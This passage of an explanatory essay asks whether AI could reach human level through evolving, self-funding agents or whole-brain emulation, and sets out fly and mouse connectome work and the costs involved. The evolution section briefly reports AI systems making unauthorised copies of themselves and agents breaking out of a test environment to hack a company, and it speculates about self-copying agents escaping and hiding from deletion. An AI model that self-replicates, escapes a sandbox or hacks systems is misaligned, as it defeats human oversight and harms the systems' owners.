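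The price of a coin is also a poor measure of an agent's ability. The valuation is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, so a billion coins reach $500,000 if the last buyer paid a twentieth of a cent for each. An agent could reproduce because it launched when demand for coins was high. One developer told Hu and Rong that the market was so hot that Adam and Eve attracted speculators almost immediately.

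Hu and Rong were more impressed by how quickly the agents diverged. Adam and Eve had the same code, but after a couple of weeks on X, Adam rejected a proposal to let the public shape his offspring while Eve welcomed it. Their memories differed, and the language model responded differently to each. This shows that the agents varied, but not that they improved. Memory could also make an agent worse. Internet trolls repeated an insult until one agent began to use it.

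Hu and Rong accept that Spore.fun did not demonstrate open-ended evolution. It produced five generations, very few compared with the thousands in the Avida experiments. The project is good evidence that an agent can pay for its own computing for several months, but no measured result supports the claim that its agents were evolving towards general intelligence.

### Can agents copy themselves without people?

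Evolution outside human control would require agents that can reproduce without a company's permission. *Reply to Boudry* (2026), by the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, cites one study in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, and another in which they made unauthorised copies on computers with security weaknesses. All three writers are worried about where this could lead, but they add that such copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

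Agents can evolve only if their copies keep running long enough to make further copies, whereas a test of copying can end as soon as the copy runs. The copies must survive on computers whose owners may be trying to remove them, and every generation must find money or free computing. The Spore.fun agents had developers, rented hardware and a social media account, but all but one disappeared.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that self-copying agents will probably escape into the wild at some point, by accident or because someone releases them. Attempts to delete them would favour whichever copies were hardest to find. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Such a race could be dangerous, but it would reward hiding and spreading, which a small, simple program may do better than a large, intelligent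 one.

One reader of Boudry's later essay objected that he had ignored a 2026 incident in which agents using OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is strong evidence that agents can act outside the limits people set for them. It would be evidence of evolution only if the more successful agents had produced altered descendants that were even more successful.

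### Breeding or natural selection?

Müller and colleagues' *Evolvable AI* distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In the "breeder" scenario, people set the goals and control reproduction. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* (2025) similarly distinguishes domesticated AI from AI that has "gone feral".

Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how close the second scenario is. They argue that anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, and that thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors then select among the results, which they think looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, even with thousands of breeders. People chose which dogs to keep, although nobody was in charge of how dogs evolved.

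Boudry's description fits the present evidence better. In all the main cases, the agents' weights changed only when people supplied a new model.

| Case | What copies inherit | What decides which agents are copied | Do earnings pay for copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Instructions and tools written by people | Anthropic's staff | No |
| Pilgrim and colleagues' markets | Rewritten instructions | Profit, under the researchers' rules | No |
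| Simulation of 512 users | Choice of model and attitude | Users who imitate successful peers | No |
| Spore.fun | Settings with random changes | Coin prices, with votes and patches by people | Yes |

However, human customers alone would not rule out the strict version, since Miller and Drexler's market also depends on them. A million customers could each choose the cheapest good translation program without any of them trying to breed a general intelligence. Programmers who invent the improvements, or investors who decide which programs to copy, would rule out the strict version.

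Drexler himself doubts that present AI faces this kind of selection. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes him as arguing that selection in AI development acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive. Drexler also notes that one "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then stop. It is then unclear which individual could earn a living or have offspring.

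### What would make the improvements accumulate?

Instructions are much easier to vary than weights, because rewriting a paragraph takes one request to a language model, while retraining needs data, expertise and far more computing. Many agents, including those of Pilgrim and colleagues, also use their model over the internet, so they could not change its weights even if they had the money. Selection therefore acts mostly on instructions, tools and users' choices. These can draw out abilities the model already has, but the gains tend to run out as the agent approaches the model's limits.

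For larger improvements to accumulate, offspring would have to inherit changes to the weights. An agent could train on its completed jobs by gradient descent and pass on the updated weights. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in a summary of Müller and colleagues' work, notes that AI could thus inherit acquired traits, which animals generally cannot do through their genes. Offspring would then start with far more information than a parent's survival alone provides, though much of the improvement would come from training rather than evolution. So far this is mostly a plan. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), for example, describes a blockchain agent with fixed weights and no offspring, and leaves heritable weights to a future extension.

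Agents would also have to keep enough profit to pay for retraining. Suppose the program that writes product descriptions has a surplus of 15 dollars a month. If retraining a copy costs 200 dollars and its first month on a server costs 40, the program needs 16 months to produce one improved offspring. Ten generations would take more than 13 years. A program with a surplus of 1,500 dollars a month could pay for ten generations in under two months. The strict version therefore probably needs agents that are already very profitable.

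Finally, people would have to not interfere with the copying. That is unlikely while a company owns the model and is responsible for what its agents do. Müller and colleagues want reproduction to remain under complete human control, and Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such rules, if governments adopted them and enforced them well, could prevent the strict version even if it were technically possible.

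### What would count as the strict version beginning?

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a group of agents can evolve. The strict version needs a more demanding test, because agents can evolve without becoming more able.

Such a test has to separate the effect of selection from the effect of upgrades. Suppose four agents score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a range of unfamiliar tasks, and leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 copies respectively. The parents averaged 55 and the copies average 62.5, so selection has added 7.5 points. If a company then releases a better model that adds 20 points to every agent, the average rises to 82.5. Someone who saw only the first and last averages would attribute the whole 27.5-point gain to selection.

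The strict version would have begun if a population of agents did all of the following for many generations:

- It paid for its computing, retraining and copies from the sale of useful work, without subsidies or speculation.
- Offspring inherited changes to their weights or code that no person had written or selected.
- Later generations could do kinds of work that their ancestors could not do with the same computing, including tasks that had played no part in selection.
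- A control population, which trained in the same way but was copied at random, improved much less.

The control group matters most, because agents that learn from their own work might improve without competition. The first sign could be modest. For example, a group of bookkeeping agents might learn to negotiate with suppliers after ten generations, while the control group could still only keep books. As of October 2026, no published experiment with language-model agents appears to have produced such a result.

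## What would it take to emulate a human brain?

The requirements for whole-brain emulation are easier to state than those for evolving human-level software, because the brain to be copied already exists. Nobody can list the abilities that competing programs would have to evolve on the way to human level. After a 2007 workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, that sets out what scanning, translation and computing would each have to achieve. The emulated brain would also need a body and surroundings.

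To emulate a brain and not just simulate it, a model must behave as the brain would for the same internal reasons, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if you asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report not having it.

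No official standard exists for how much detail a brain emulation needs. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, proposes that a biologically faithful one would need at least a verified wiring diagram of all the neurons, various cell types, connections that grow and disappear, neurons modelled in several parts, interacting chemical signals, timing to the millisecond and a virtual body.

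### Scanning

A scan must show which neurons connect to which. Axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, can be as thin as about 50 nanometres, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Researchers therefore usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that are 10 to 20 nanometres across.

The first step is preservation. Technicians pump chemicals through the brain at death to fix its structure, then remove and stain it. Laboratories do this routinely with small samples, but Sandberg and Bostrom point out that emulation would require preserving much larger volumes with far less damage.

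Technicians then cut the brain into slabs about a millimetre thick, because larger pieces don't fit the equipment and chemicals take too long to soak through them. For electron microscopy, they usually cut the slabs again into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Every fibre that crosses a cut has to be matched on both sides. Expansion microscopy is an alternative in which researchers embed a slice in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue evenly. If the slice expands 24-fold, two points 15 nanometres apart end up 360 nanometres apart, far enough for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. This method also lets researchers label particular proteins, whereas electron microscopy reveals little about molecules.

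Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty of the best electron microscopes would take about four years to image a mouse brain at 10 nanometres. A human brain contains about 2,400 times as many voxels, so imaging it in the same time would take about 48,000 microscopes. At two bytes per voxel, the images would take up 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 × 10^21 bytes), or about 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Current methods can compress such images 128-fold, which would reduce this to about 19 exabytes, or about a thousandth of the world's storage.

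Software then traces each neuron from one image to the next. If the images are 20 nanometres apart, an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 of them. Software that loses the axon once in a million images has a 95% chance of following it to the end. An axon ten centimetres long crosses 5 million images, so the chance falls below 1%. These errors can split one neuron into pieces, leaving fibres that stop for no reason, or merge separate neurons into a cell with two bodies.

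Other errors are harder to notice. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) cites a finding that different reconstructions of a fly's compass circuit can vary about as much as the circuits of different flies. Such differences can stop a trained model of the circuit from working.

Barcoding could make tracing errors less serious. Each neuron would produce a combination of proteins that acts as its barcode, so software could recognise two pieces of the same cell without following the fibre between them. If there are 25 proteins and each is either present or absent, there are 2^25, or about 34 million, combinations. Roughly 2,400 neurons in a human brain would share each barcode, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that only about 10 million of the 80 billion neurons would connect to a neuron with the same one. However, viruses have to carry the genes for these proteins into the living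 brain, and one promising virus reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells.

### Translation

A wiring diagram might show that neuron A has six synapses onto neuron B, but not how strongly a signal from A affects B. Some synapses are "silent" because they lack the receptors they need to respond, and according to Sandberg and Bostrom, they look the same as active ones under an electron microscope. The diagram also omits how easily each neuron fires and how quickly it adds up its inputs.

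Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how neurons respond, also make emulation harder. They can switch a network from one pattern of activity to another, so the same wiring can behave differently from one hour to the next. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, do appear in a scan, but nobody knows how much they matter to what the brain computes.

A map of the brain at a single moment also doesn't show how experience would change the synapses. An emulation with the right connections but the wrong learning rules might hold a sensible conversation and remember nothing about it the next day.

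Sometimes a bad translation would be obvious, because the model's neurons would stop firing or all fire at once. But wrong settings can also compensate for one another. Liu describes an earlier set of 50 models of the fly's visual system that other researchers had trained to detect motion. Two groups of these models had nearly equal average errors, 5.297 and 5.316. Yet one type of neuron responded most strongly to opposite directions of motion in the two groups, so at least one group was detecting motion differently from real flies.

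### Can function be predicted from structure?

*Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics* (2021) reports general agreement that synaptic wiring alone is not enough to predict what a neural circuit will do. It is harder to say whether a more detailed scan would be enough.

Some evidence suggests that scans of brain tissue could reveal how its neurons and synapses function. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which researchers measured the strength of synapses in a slice of mouse cortex, then examined the same tissue under an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger. Synapses that excite the next neuron also tend to look different from those that inhibit it. The activity of certain genes in a neuron is strongly correlated with its electrical properties, so a scan that measured gene activity could help to determine properties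 that the cell's shape doesn't reveal.

Results for whole neurons are more mixed. Sandberg and Bostrom cite studies that found a link between shape and firing pattern in one common type of cortical neuron, and another study that found none. Synaptic strength therefore looks like the easiest property to infer from a scan. The evidence that a scan could reveal learning rules or the effects of neuromodulators is much weaker.

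Liu tested how far wiring determines function in models of three fly circuits. Researchers often compare a model with the fly's real wiring to one with shuffled wiring, and conclude that the wiring matters if the real version does better. But they may first adjust the unmeasured settings until the real version works, then use the same settings for the shuffled version, which puts the shuffled version at a disadvantage. Liu compared this method with tuning each version separately, and with tuning each separately while restricting the settings to values consistent with independent measurements.

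Some results were the same under every method. The circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing needed its real layout to keep a stable signal, and learning worked better when separate dopamine neurons handled reward and punishment. But on memory for smells, the real wiring scored 0.09 higher than a shuffled version when Liu tuned each separately, and 0.09 lower when the settings had to be realistic.

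The difference depended on what share of the active smell neurons belonged to one subtype. Imaging of flies suggests about 44%, and at that share the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all. Flies do learn smells, so the model must be missing something. Even with a complete wiring diagram of a fly's brain, researchers can misjudge what a circuit does because of a single unmeasured quantity.

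Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to collect activity recordings, a wiring diagram and molecular data from the same animal. If the wiring came from one fly and the recordings from another, nobody could tell whether a mismatch between the model and the recordings was due to a bad model or to differences between the flies. Researchers should also record activity while switching particular neurons on or off with light, because many different models often fit passive recordings.

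One proposal is to start with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies. Researchers would learn from these animals how structure and molecules determine function, then apply the results to mammals, in which recording every neuron may remain impossible for a long time. The plan is sensible, but it assumes that what holds in small animals also holds in people. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that the link between a neuron's shape and its function could vary between species. If it does, researchers may have no complete recording of a human brain with which to detect the mistake.

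### Running the model

The computing required depends on which details the model includes. Sandberg and Bostrom define eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum mechanics. A workshop participant, John Fiala, argued that capturing what is specific to one brain would take at least level 4, in which the model tracks when each neuron fires. Level 5 divides neurons into small compartments and tracks the electrical currents in each, and the levels after that add more and more chemistry.

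The table gives the roadmap's estimates for emulating a human brain at normal speed. The last column compares them with El Capitan, a leading supercomputer that performs 1.74 × 10^18 operations per second, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. This comparison assumes that El Capitan has enough memory.

| Level | What the model adds | Memory (terabytes) | Computing (FLOPS) | Time El Capitan needs for one second of brain activity |
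|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | Firing of neurons, state of synapses | 8,000 | 10^18 | 0.6 seconds |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, voltages and currents | 10,000 | 10^22 | 1.6 hours |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 67 days |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 | 1.8 years |
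| 8. Protein complexes | States of groups of proteins | 10^8 | 10^27 | 18 years |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where these groups are in the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 | 18,000 years |
| 10. Single molecules | Position and speed of each molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2 × 10^17 years |

At level 4, El Capitan is fast enough but has only about 5,400 terabytes of memory, two-thirds of what the model needs. The roadmap's estimate of the computing speed needed at this level may also be too low. The roadmap's inputs are 10^15 connections, 10 operations per connection and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10^19 FLOPS. If that figure is right, El Capitan would need about six seconds to simulate each second of brain activity.

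Moving from level 4 to level 5 requires only a quarter more memory but 10,000 times as much computing power. At level 5, El Capitan would take nearly 16 years to simulate one day of the emulation's life. That might be enough to show that emulation is possible, but the emulation would be too slow to do a job.

Most people at the 2007 workshop expected to need something between levels 4 and 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that the first emulations would need level 8 or 9. A later forecasting model from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute draws the level at random from a distribution centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level. That spread covers computing requirements from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOPS, a ten-million-fold range.

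The levels are also loosely defined. The roadmap's figure for level 5 assumes 10,000 compartments per neuron. In their more detailed scenario, Zanichelli and colleagues use five compartments per neuron and conclude that one of today's largest AI computing clusters might be able to run a human brain. This is better evidence that computers can run a simplified brain than that they can emulate a person. The scenario leaves out neuromodulators, glia and lasting changes to synapses, so the emulation could not form new memories.

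Communication between chips may be a bigger difficulty than raw speed. Simulated neurons on one chip constantly have to send signals to neurons on others. Peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while the capacity of the connections between chips has grown only 1.4-fold in the same period. Over 20 years, those rates multiply speed by 59,000 and connection capacity by 29.

Simulating a body and its surroundings would take less than a thousandth of the computing needed for a level 4 emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 10^14 FLOPS for a detailed model of the body's muscles, and several times that for surroundings that would convince all the senses. Early tests could use a much cruder simulation, similar to a video game.

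It is less clear how closely the body must resemble the original. People's motor skills are tuned to the length and weight of their own limbs, and hormones affect mood and motivation. An emulation with a poorly matched body might be unable to stand up, or its temperament might change. But people who lose a limb or whose inner ear stops working remain the same people, which suggests that an emulation could adapt to an unfamiliar body if its learning rules worked.

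### Would a coarse model be enough?

The case for a coarse model depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that details below some level average out and can be ignored. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up and fades without following every atom, for example, but turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small eddies keep changing the large ones. If brains have scale separation at some level above individual molecules, a model at that level could be an emulation. If they lack it at every level, whole-brain emulation is infeasible.

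There are good reasons to expect some averaging. Brains function despite a lot of random noise in their synapses, so they probably don't rely on details smaller than the noise. About 200 chemicals are involved in changing the strength of synapses, but many may do the same few basic jobs. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* (2020) also argues that a network's function probably doesn't depend on the exact strength of every synapse. Its method identifies the connections every network would need to produce a given set of responses, and leaves the others free to vary.

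The opposing evidence is that small details can have large effects. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision. The branches of a neuron can perform calculations of their own, which a model will miss if it treats the whole cell as a point. A synapse may become stronger or weaker depending on which of two neurons fires first, even when they fire less than five milliseconds apart. Lasting memories also require changes in gene activity, which the roadmap includes only at level 7 and more detailed levels. It is unknown whether a simpler rule could replace this chemistry.

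The result about single neurons is less damaging than it sounds, because an emulation doesn't have to make the same choice as the original every time. With slightly different noise, the original might have chosen differently too. Learning is a more serious problem because errors can accumulate. If a faulty rule multiplies a synapse's strength by an extra 1% at every update and nothing corrects it, the synapse will be 2.7 times as strong as it should be after 100 updates. A coarse model could therefore reproduce someone's brain activity quite well for a minute but fail to do so over a year.

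Sandberg and Bostrom add that the first emulation may need more detail than later ones, because nobody will yet know which details are safe to leave out. Anyone estimating when emulation will first arrive should therefore be wary of assuming the least detailed level that could work in principle.

### How would anyone know that it worked?

An emulation cannot match the original brain's activity exactly for long, because tiny differences grow. The roadmap therefore accepts any deviation smaller than the brain's own noise. For example, if a fish's neurons respond slightly differently each time it sees the same moving stripes, the emulation's response only needs to fall within the range of those responses.

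ZAPBench tests models of young zebrafish against recordings from more than 70,000 neurons. A model receives 10 seconds of activity and must predict the next 30 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this one of the most advanced tests available, but a purely statistical model could do well on it without resembling a brain. Matching recorded activity is therefore not enough to distinguish an emulation from a simulation.

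Experiments that interfere with the brain are more informative. Researchers could silence the same neuron in a fish and in its model, and check whether both stop turning towards prey. They could also change the model's wiring. *Bringing Anatomical Information into Neuronal Network Models* (2020) suggests that a model is better supported if this change stops it from matching the recordings. Liu's results show that this test works only if researchers retune the altered model before testing it. Otherwise it might fail only because its settings were meant for the original wiring.

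Other tests measure behaviour. In the proposed "embodied Turing test", a virtual animal passes if it behaves just like the real one, so a virtual beaver would have to build dams. The test is a valuable check on the whole system, although an engineer could probably write a dam-building program without copying a beaver's brain.

Perhaps the best test of an emulation is whether memories survive. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal such as a snail or an insect before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation has the trained response. For example, researchers could teach one snail to avoid a smell, leave a second snail untrained and emulate both. If only the first emulation avoids the smell, the scan must have captured the memory and the translation preserved it.

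The same approach could work for people, but it would need preparation. Before the scan, which destroys the brain, a volunteer could write down a hundred facts recorded nowhere else and seal the list. A good emulation would recall most of the facts, while a simulation based on the volunteer's letters and emails would have to guess.

### A working brain or a particular person?

An emulation could behave like a normal human and still fail the sealed-list test. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn, from an "individual" emulation, which also keeps most of one person's memories and skills.

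Emulating a generic human brain may be considerably easier than emulating a particular person's. If a slab of tissue is damaged, engineers can fill the gap with data from another brain. They can also use typical values for each type of neuron, and start again with a new brain if something goes wrong. These methods wouldn't work well for a particular person, because there is only one brain to scan, and its departures from the typical pattern may be what make it that person's.

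Even a generic brain could not be built simply by averaging real ones. Sandberg and Bostrom report that different combinations of ion channels can produce the same activity in a neuron, but each combination has to be fairly precise. Suppose a neuron works if two kinds of channel have strengths of 1 and 9, or of 9 and 1. Averaging the two combinations gives 5 and 5, which may not work.

A generic brain would also lack what people learn over a lifetime. It might be able to become an accountant but need years of schooling first, unless it ran faster than a human brain. An emulation of an accountant could start work as soon as it got used to its new body. Like neuromorphic AI, a generic brain that finished its education would be a borderline case for the claim about which comes first.

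## How fast is brain mapping and simulation progressing?

Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a roundworm and a fruit fly, and small pieces of mouse and human brains. Recording what all those neurons do has been harder, and no model of any animal yet has every component an emulation needs, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). The table combines figures from that essay with figures Zanichelli and colleagues collected in 2025.

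| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Largest recordings of single neurons | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons, for minutes | Crawling, simple responses to the senses |
| Larval zebrafish | Roughly 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, correction of the maps under way | About 80% of the brain | Some eye movements, swimming with a moving background |
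| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain, about 166,000 with the nerve cord | Complete | Tens of thousands | Feeding, grooming, some reflexes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Activity in parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | Very small areas, in patients | No behaviour |

### Forty years with a worm's wiring

The first connectome took 15 years. The biologist John White and his colleagues traced the neurons of *C. elegans* with coloured pens on printed microscope images, because their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, was too limited for the task. The map they published in 1986 combined parts of five animals and showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically.

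Nobody has yet turned the worm's wiring into an emulation. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, can make a virtual worm crawl, but information in its model flows only from the neurons to the body. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, adds basic sensory input and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement.

Simulation is difficult partly because signals don't only follow the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, a class of such chemicals, which is about as many as it has neurons.

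The worm's neurons are also hard to record. One team recorded about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 crawling worms for 16 minutes each, taking fewer than two images per second. A crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow.

Critics of brain emulation often ask how we could emulate billions of neurons when the worm's 300 have proved too difficult. Schons replies that small animals aren't always easier, since each species needs its own methods and some larger animals move less under a microscope. That fairly explains why recording has been slow, but the worm still shows that the other data a working model needs can come decades after the connectome is finished.

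### The fly's wiring is complete

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, from MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research, reports that this took six years and hundreds of scientists, with help from AI tools and proofreaders around the world.

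Maps that include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, soon followed. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) announced one from a male fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) called it the largest brain map to date when the map was formally published that September. Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) reported a map of the brain and nerve cord in June.

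The best-known model of the fly's brain, by Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024), is very simple. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires if its charge reaches a threshold. All the neurons have the same settings. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, and the sending neuron's predicted neurotransmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits.

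When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis. Even without any training, the model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions. However, most of the simulated neurons stayed inactive during these tests, and the model did not include learning, hormones or hunger.

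Computing power is not the obstacle at this scale. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes running a connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single reprogrammable chip.

### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". A few days earlier, one of the company's founders had posted a video of a virtual fly that walked around a sandpit, cleaned itself and ate pieces of banana while dots representing its neurons flickered beside it.

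Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes a more modest claim. The company had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body that other researchers had built from X-ray scans of a fly. The system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model updates the activity of its neurons.
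3. The software reads a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and converts their activity into commands such as "turn left". Eon's team chose these neurons by hand.
4. Controllers that have already learned to imitate a real fly's movements carry out the command, which changes what the virtual fly senses.

The brain model therefore did not compute the leg movements. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do that, and Eon's model left them out. Eon also acknowledged that the activity in the visual system was "somewhat decorative", because it had little effect on behaviour.

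Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video. Kenneth Hayworth, a brain preservation researcher who advised Eon, said he had told the company not to claim a fly upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. The foundation Carboncopies called for careful definitions and agreed measures of success.

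Andregg defended the wording by saying that uploading comes in degrees. Preserving Hope answers that, by that standard, Shiu's brain model was already a partial upload before Eon used it. This objection seems right. Eon's fly is a simulation, and the video cannot show how much the connectome contributed to it.

### What can the wiring do in a body?

A better test compares the real wiring with a shuffled version. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a network of 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, using the settings from Shiu's model unchanged. They tested 15 pathways whose role in real flies is known. A pathway passed if it produced the expected response and stopped doing so when the researchers shuffled the connections.

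Seven of the 15 passed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input. Some failures were due to information missing from the map. For example, a large neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump could not activate the motor neuron for jumping, because in real flies the two are mainly connected by gap junctions that the map doesn't show. The pathway worked once the researchers added this connection by hand.

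At first, the network responded far too strongly to smells. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which are important for learning about smells. In the model, it activated 68% of them, and most stayed active after the odour had gone. Minnick and colleagues had to reduce the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength to bring the number of active cells into a realistic range.

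They also put the network into a simulated body and had it search for 32 odour sources in nine arenas with walls. It found 95% of them. A shuffled version that kept each neuron's number of connections found 18%, and a random walk at the same speed found about 7%. This looks like strong evidence that the fly's wiring produced the navigation.

Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the system and, in *The cyborg fly*, disputes that conclusion. In the rebuilt version, a rule written by the programmers steered the fly, and the network supplied only one number, representing the odour's attractiveness. If such a rule turns the fly towards the stronger smell by an amount that depends on this number, any network that produces a suitable number will lead the fly to the odour, and a shuffled network will fail if its number is close to zero. The comparison with a shuffled network would then show that the wiring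 affects the number, but not that the wiring can navigate.

Muñoz Arias also ran complete connectomes from a male and a female fly in simulated bodies. Sugar made both extend the proboscis in every run. When a simulated push bent a leg, the motor neurons resisted it, and this reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors. But neither network could hold the body upright, coordinate six legs or fly stably without extra controllers.

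The shuffling experiments give some idea of how accurate a map needs to be. The feeding response survived when Muñoz Arias exchanged connections between neurons of the same type, but it nearly disappeared when the synapse counts were shuffled. But the leg reflex weakened in most tests even when connections moved only within a type. A map accurate enough for one behaviour may therefore be too rough for another.

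### From fish to mice

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so microscopes can record activity in far more of their brains than is possible in most animals. Over about five years, researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded one larva's brain activity as it performed simple tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. The recordings are used in the ZAPBench test, and together with the scan they will give modellers both the activity and the wiring of a single fish's brain.

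The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons expected the full connectome in 2026, although Live Science listed larval zebrafish among the next targets when it reported on the male fly's map. The recordings show changes in calcium inside the cells, usually between one and 30 times a second, which is too slow to capture every time a neuron fires. Methods that measure voltage are faster, and some can now follow tens of thousands of neurons in zebrafish, but only for short periods.

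The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue comes from MICrONS, a project that published its results in 2025. It covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and includes recordings of activity from the same tissue. People have corrected the tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons. The next projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, and a US National Institutes of Health programme plans to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

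Published models of mouse visual cortex range from 50,000 neurons, according to Schons, to 230,000, according to the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation that helped produce the MICrONS map. Even the larger model covers about 0.3% of the mouse's neurons.

### What do brain-sized simulations show?

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to simulate.

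Nobody had mapped the connections between these neurons, so the researchers estimated them from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The scan was much too coarse to show individual cells. The researchers also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. The simulation shows that a computer can run a network with as many neurons as a person has, but the network contains almost none of the information that makes one brain different from another.

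*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a similar model of one hemisphere of the human cortex. It notes that such models rely on extensive assumptions, and that their size and the computing power they need make them harder to fit to a particular person than simpler models. Emulating an individual requires this fitting.

The number of simulated neurons is a poor measure of progress. According to Schons, about 20 graphics processors could run 70 million very simple neurons, so a mouse-sized network is already affordable, but researchers still lack the data to make it behave like a mouse.

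### How fast is the cost falling?

The first worm connectome cost about 16,500 dollars per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on small animals cost about 100 dollars per neuron, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) forecasts a fall towards one dollar by 2030.

That projection requires the cost to fall much faster than it has in the past. Between 1986 and 2025 it fell 165-fold, halving about every five years. To fall from $100 in 2025 to $1 in 2030, it would have to halve every nine months. At the earlier rate, it would not reach $1 until about 2060.

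In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading, in which people correct the software's mistakes, would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years.

A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, so that works out to 100 to 300 dollars of proofreading per neuron. The table shows what proofreading a mouse brain and a human brain would cost at several prices per neuron.

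| Price per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000, Schons's figure for proofreading a rodent neuron | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $300, Wellcome's upper estimate | $21 billion | $26 trillion |
| $100, Wellcome's lower estimate | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1, projected for 2030 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

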